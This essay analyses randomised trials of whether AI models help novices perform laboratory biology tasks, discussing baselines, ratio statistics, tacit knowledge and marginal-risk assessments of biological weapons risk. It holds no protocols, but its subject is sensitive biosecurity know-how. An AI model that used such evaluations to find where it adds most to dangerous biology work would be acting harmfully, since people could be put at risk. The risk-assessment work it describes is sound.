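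The core sequence provides much weaker evidence, because only five people completed it without AI and four with it. The ratio of 0.79 has an uncertainty range of 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are consistent with AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues calculate that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%. The result therefore does not prove that AI made no difference.

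Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked, a larger share of the group with AI reached the step. They describe the benefit as modest, which seems fair for the models they tested.

None of this shows how AI's contribution compares with the internet's. AI added 14 percentage points to beginners' success rate at cell culture, but the trial didn't measure how many similar beginners would have succeeded with text alone. If 10% would have, the internet added 45 points, and if 50% would have, it added 5.

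### Why ratios can mislead

A success rate can't exceed 100%, so the most an AI tutor can multiply it by depends on the baseline. A perfect tutor would multiply a baseline of 55.3% by only 1.8, but a baseline of 6.6% by about 15. Comparing two such tutors by these ratios would make one seem far better, even though everyone succeeded with both.

For the same reason, we can't apply a ratio from one task to another. Hong and colleagues say their pooled estimate makes ratios above 2.6 unlikely. Multiplying a 6.6% success rate by 2.6 gives 17%, but multiplying cell culture's 55.3% by 2.6 gives 144%, which is impossible.

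Percentage points avoid this problem and show how many extra people succeed. If 1,000 beginners attempted cell culture, a gain of 13.6 points would mean 136 more successes. But points can make a change at a very low baseline look trivial. A rise from 0.1% to 1% is less than one point, yet ten people in 1,000 would succeed instead of one. If the task is dangerous, those nine extra people could matter more than 136 extra people who can culture cells. The clearest way to report a comparison is to give both success rates, so that readers can calculate the other measures themselves.

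Odds ratios cause further confusion. Zhang and colleagues tested novices on biology problems done on a computer and report that AI made the novices 4.16 times more accurate. But they also report that accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is about 3.4 times. The 4.16 appears to be an odds ratio, because the range they give for it is for an odds ratio, and multiplying the odds by 4.16 takes 5% to 18%, close to what they found. The improvement was large either way, but "4.16 times more accurate" overstates it.

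### The results are for mid-2025 models

At the start of the Active Site trial, participants with AI were using models including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 became available around the sixth week of the eight-week study, and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last week. The companies' safety classifiers, which block requests that look dangerous, were switched off. The trial therefore estimates what these models could contribute without those safeguards, and an ordinary user might have got less help.

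A reanalysis by two research organisations, SecureBio and RAND, provides better evidence on how the results might change. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) used participants' notebooks and conversations with AI to work out why so few had succeeded at molecular cloning. The original analysis had recorded 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials. Only 12 of them finished, so it looked as though most had failed for lack of hands-on skill.

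But many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had used the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded, a respectable rate for beginners. The models had often given incorrect advice about which pieces to use.

If all 60 people who requested materials had received correct advice, and 41% of them had then succeeded, the AI group's success rate would have been about 32%, well above the internet group's 18%. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because the 29 who got the planning right may also have been better at lab work. Still, mistakes in the models' advice could have hidden a substantial contribution from AI.

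Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. They expect future trials to find a larger effect. This forecast is reasonable, but they tested only the newer models' answers and did not test new beginners. No published laboratory trial appears to have compared 2026 models with the internet alone.

In a more recent trial from another field, Brosch, Langer and colleagues (*Task Expansion with Generative AI*, 2026) gave 673 German IT apprentices work-related tasks, with or without AI. On tasks beyond their training, AI raised performance by 26 to 31 percentage points. Gains tended to be larger on tasks where apprentices did worst without AI. These were computer tasks, where an AI model can produce much of the answer itself, so the results are a poor guide to work done by hand.

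*Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, recommends running such laboratory trials every six months, because a rigorous trial takes much longer than the gap between model releases. Otherwise, each published estimate of AI's contribution will describe models that people have stopped using.

### Three conclusions people draw from the baseline

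People use what novices can do without AI to support at least three predictions about AI. In two of them, AI will add little, but for opposite reasons.

| Argument | Text to internet | Internet to AI | Where AI should help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| The internet already taught the skill | Large gain | Small gain | Tasks with few good tutorials |
| Bodily skill resists all instruction | Small gain | Small gain | Reading and planning |
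| Video lacked personal feedback | Moderate gain | Possibly large gain | Tasks where learners can show or describe what went wrong |

AI's largest gain, in percentage points, was in cell culture, even though beginners rated YouTube highly for it and 55% of them succeeded with the internet alone. This is the opposite of what we would expect if AI only repeated what tutorials say and so had little to add where good ones exist. It doesn't refute that argument, because the uncertainty range includes zero. But 45% of beginners failed with the internet alone, so better advice could still have helped.

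If AI and tutorials teach roughly the same things, someone who already has one will gain little from the other, even if either would be very useful alone. AI might therefore add little today even if it could replace much of the internet. To test this, a trial would need a group with access to AI but no other online material.

Most beginners learned cell culture without a teacher, which is strong evidence against the claim that bodily skill resists all instruction. That claim predicts that novices will fail at hands-on tasks with or without AI, and that AI will help mainly with planning. On that view, AI should have helped most with molecular cloning, but the AI group did slightly worse at it, partly because the models made planning mistakes. These results suggest that poor advice was a bigger obstacle than this claim implies.

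Tacit knowledge may still be a barrier for more delicate techniques. When a trained scientist at the Venter Institute sat beside an expert and still got a hundredth of her results, nobody could say what he was doing wrong. An AI model probably couldn't have identified the problem either. But the procedure was new and unusually difficult, so the example doesn't show that routine ones are equally hard to teach.

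**Video lacked personal feedback.** The resuscitation trials suggest that people can learn from video and practice if they get feedback on their mistakes. A learner can show an AI model a photograph, answer its questions about what happened and get suggestions for what to change, which isn't possible with a recording. If this feedback is what AI adds, it should reduce wasted attempts, speed up progress and help more as models get better at diagnosis. It should help little when a mistake leaves no sign that the learner can report.

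The trial gives some support to the idea that AI helps by giving feedback. People with AI needed fewer attempts at cell culture and typically passed the pipetting test after five attempts instead of eight. Most of them uploaded images for the models to analyse. But people who uploaded more images or used AI more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. Feedback may still have helped, since people who are struggling have more reason to ask for it, but a large effect would be easier to believe if the heaviest users had done better. As the trial went on, participants with AI also came to think it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

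Zhang and colleagues found better evidence for feedback on written problems. With AI access, the estimated share of answers in which someone corrected a major error rose by 37 percentage points, though the range was very wide, from 6 to 67. Correcting a written answer is also much easier than diagnosing a failed experiment, because the text contains all the information the model needs.

Models may now be better at this. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduces 100 tasks that test how well AI agents interpret raw data from routine laboratory work, including failed experiments and ambiguous images. It reports improvements from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, and remaining weaknesses. But the tasks use data that someone has already collected, while a beginner at the bench has to know which measurement to make and notice that something needs explaining.

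The feedback argument fits the evidence best of the three, but the evidence so far shows only that AI might fill the gap. Researchers could test it properly by adding a group of beginners who can send text and photographs to a human expert. If the expert's help raised success to 90% and AI's raised it to 69%, feedback would clearly matter and the models would be giving too little of it. If the expert made no difference either, better models probably wouldn't help much.

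### Can the missing know-how be put into words?

AI models mostly communicate in words, so people who disagree about what AI adds often argue about whether tacit knowledge can be made explicit. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments are wrong to treat the need for tacit knowledge as reassuring. In an earlier version, from June 2025, they wrote that assessments "mistakenly assume" that developing a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge.

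The paper breaks the supposed tacit knowledge down into smaller capabilities, such as getting materials, choosing between alternatives and solving problems as they arise, and assesses whether a model can give useful guidance on each. It tested three models from 2024 on recovering a live virus, judged their guidance accurate and concluded that models could already guide a motivated person through the work.

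Brent and McKelvey's main historical example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist who built a bomb in 2011. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a summary of their argument by a writer at the University of Virginia, explains that he had no formal scientific training and relied heavily on online sources. His notes show that following instructions was not enough, because he repeatedly had to solve unexpected problems. Brent and McKelvey think his work was more complex than the laboratory techniques used with animal viruses.

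Breivik's case is strong evidence against the view that complicated work always requires a teacher. However, he had no AI model. If his success shows anything about biology, it shows that the internet could already help a determined person a great deal, which would leave less for AI to add for someone like him. It is also only one case, it tells us nothing about how many people tried something similar and gave up, and success in chemistry is a poor guide to success in biology.

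The test of the models has a different weakness. Experts who check answers for accuracy measure the quality of the advice, not what a beginner would do with it. Active Site gave beginners newer models than the ones Brent and McKelvey questioned, and the group with AI was no more likely than the group without it to complete the core sequence.

In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* (2026), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues, by contrast, that a protocol written by AI is still explicit knowledge and so has the same limits as any other protocol. Beginners can't judge whether it is correct, and even a perfect one won't give them the skill to follow it or adapt it to their own water, equipment and ingredients. She accepts that AI may help experts diagnose problems, though they would still have to test its suggestions in the laboratory.

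She is right that beginners have trouble spotting bad advice. Dozens of Active Site's participants used the wrong DNA or the wrong method, many of them after consulting a model. But better models could weaken this part of her argument most, because beginners don't need to catch mistakes that a model no longer makes. She is also right that instructions do not confer skill, but this matters less than it sounds, because instructions plus several weeks of practice were enough for most beginners to learn cell culture.

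The two sides disagree partly because they mean different things by tacit knowledge. Brent and McKelvey treat knowledge as no longer tacit once somebody can express it, while Ben Ouagrham-Gormley means personal and communal knowledge that no list of tips can replace. Both could be right, since a model may put many useful things into words but leave out others that matter.

Whether know-how can be put into words doesn't determine how much AI will help. Polanyi's formula for balancing a bicycle is explicit but useless to a cyclist, and people learn to ride without it. AI could raise a beginner's chance of success by telling them what to practise and change, even if it never put the skill into words.

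Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument is strongest for whole projects. She points out that a biological agent is not yet a weapon, and that each later stage requires different skills and can spoil the work done before it. Active Site's trial tested separate tasks and included none of those later stages, so any estimate of what AI adds to a complete weapons programme is mostly guesswork.

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (October 2026), a more recent reply to the sceptics, makes the narrower claim that the simplest way to misuse biology requires only foundational laboratory skills, so it is a mistake to rely on people's inexperience for security. If so, the barrier is low with or without AI, because the task is easier than people assume. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak wrote the paper on behalf of SecureBio scientists with about 60 years of laboratory experience between them. That experience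 is relevant, but experts can forget how much they know, as the virologists who forecast the Active Site results may have done.

### How "marginal risk" assessments define the comparison

Official and academic assessments of AI usually measure marginal risk, the risk that AI adds beyond what people could already do without it. In biology, the usual comparison is with the internet. RAND (2024), for example, had teams write attack plans to test whether AI made an attack more feasible than information already online did. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review co-written by Sara Hooker, also compared AI with internet access and found no meaningful increase in risk from the models then available.

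The pre-AI baseline is the right comparison for judging what AI adds, but people sometimes compare only the information available. The review quotes the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which concluded in January 2024 that AI models did not significantly increase the risk of a biological weapon because they provided no information beyond what was already on the internet. The conclusion may have been right at the time, but the reason isn't sufficient. A tutor who adds no information to the textbook can still help a student pass by finding the relevant page, explaining it and correcting mistakes.

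Zhang and colleagues' results illustrate both the commission's point and its limits. On one long virology problem, the researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper. Participants scored 58% without AI and 53% with it, which was not a meaningful difference. On a separate virology troubleshooting test, participants had to find information themselves. Those with only the internet scored 5%, and those with AI scored 28%. The tasks differed in other ways, and the researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions for the long problem. But it makes sense that AI adds less when someone has already supplied the right document.

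The review also requires more than a comparison of test scores. To show that AI increases biological risk, researchers need a sound account of how AI would cause harm and a robust way to test it. Access to information is only one step toward harm, since someone must then make the material and release it.

A gain at one stage can therefore have a small effect on the whole project. Suppose someone has a 1% chance of completing a harmless project with many independent stages, one of which is cell culture. If AI raises their chance of success at that stage from 55.3% to 68.8% and changes nothing else, their chance of finishing rises to about 1.25%. The effect would be larger if AI helped at every stage, and zero if another stage remained impossible.

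Governments may know more about real attackers and their technical difficulties than these studies show, but much of the important evidence is confidential. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), AI's real-world effect on weapons development was unclear because of secrecy, bans on testing and a need for better evaluations. The public therefore has to judge how much risk AI adds from baselines measured on volunteers.

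### Choices that change the baseline

Even in a good trial, how much AI appears to add depends on whose baseline researchers measure. A student who already cultures cells successfully nine times out of ten can gain at most 10 percentage points from AI on that task. But AI might help the same student with advanced work that a complete beginner couldn't start, so a small gain for novices wouldn't show that AI adds little for a graduate student. Brent and McKelvey complain that existing tests overlook people who already have some skill, and GovAI recommends piloting trials with experts.

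AI would probably have added less if Active Site had let its participants ask other people questions. Whether a trial should allow this depends on whom it is meant to represent. Someone planning violence would take a risk by asking, so a model that answers privately could be more valuable to them than it was to the trial's volunteers.

The year matters because both the internet and AI keep changing. The internet had more videos and answered questions in 2025 than in 2010, so the trial's 55% for cell culture is not an estimate of what beginners could have done in 2010. Some recent web pages also contain AI-written text. A trial that blocks chatbots can't remove all of it, so even the internet-only group may benefit indirectly from AI.

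AI answers in search results make a clean comparison even harder. Active Site blocked these answers. Zhang and colleagues told participants without AI to use the search engine's "Web" tab, which omits them. They recorded AI use on their own platform but could not rule out that participants had used it elsewhere.

If some people in the internet-only group secretly use AI, the trial will underestimate AI's contribution. Suppose AI adds 20 points, but half of the internet-only group uses it and benefits fully. That group's success rate rises by 10 points, and the measured difference falls from 20 to 10. This was probably a minor problem for Active Site, because only four of the 76 people in its internet-only group reported using AI. Even if all four had received its full benefit, the true gain in cell culture would have been about 14.3 points instead of 13.6. It would be a much bigger problem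 for a study that simply told people to use the internet as they normally do.

Treating AI search answers as part of the ordinary internet can hide a large change over time. If five successive models each add 4 percentage points to a beginner's chance of success, every release will look minor compared with the one before, although together they add 20 points to the pre-AI baseline. Including AI search answers in the baseline would be reasonable for a company deciding whether a new model adds anything to what people can already use, but it doesn't show how much AI has added in total.
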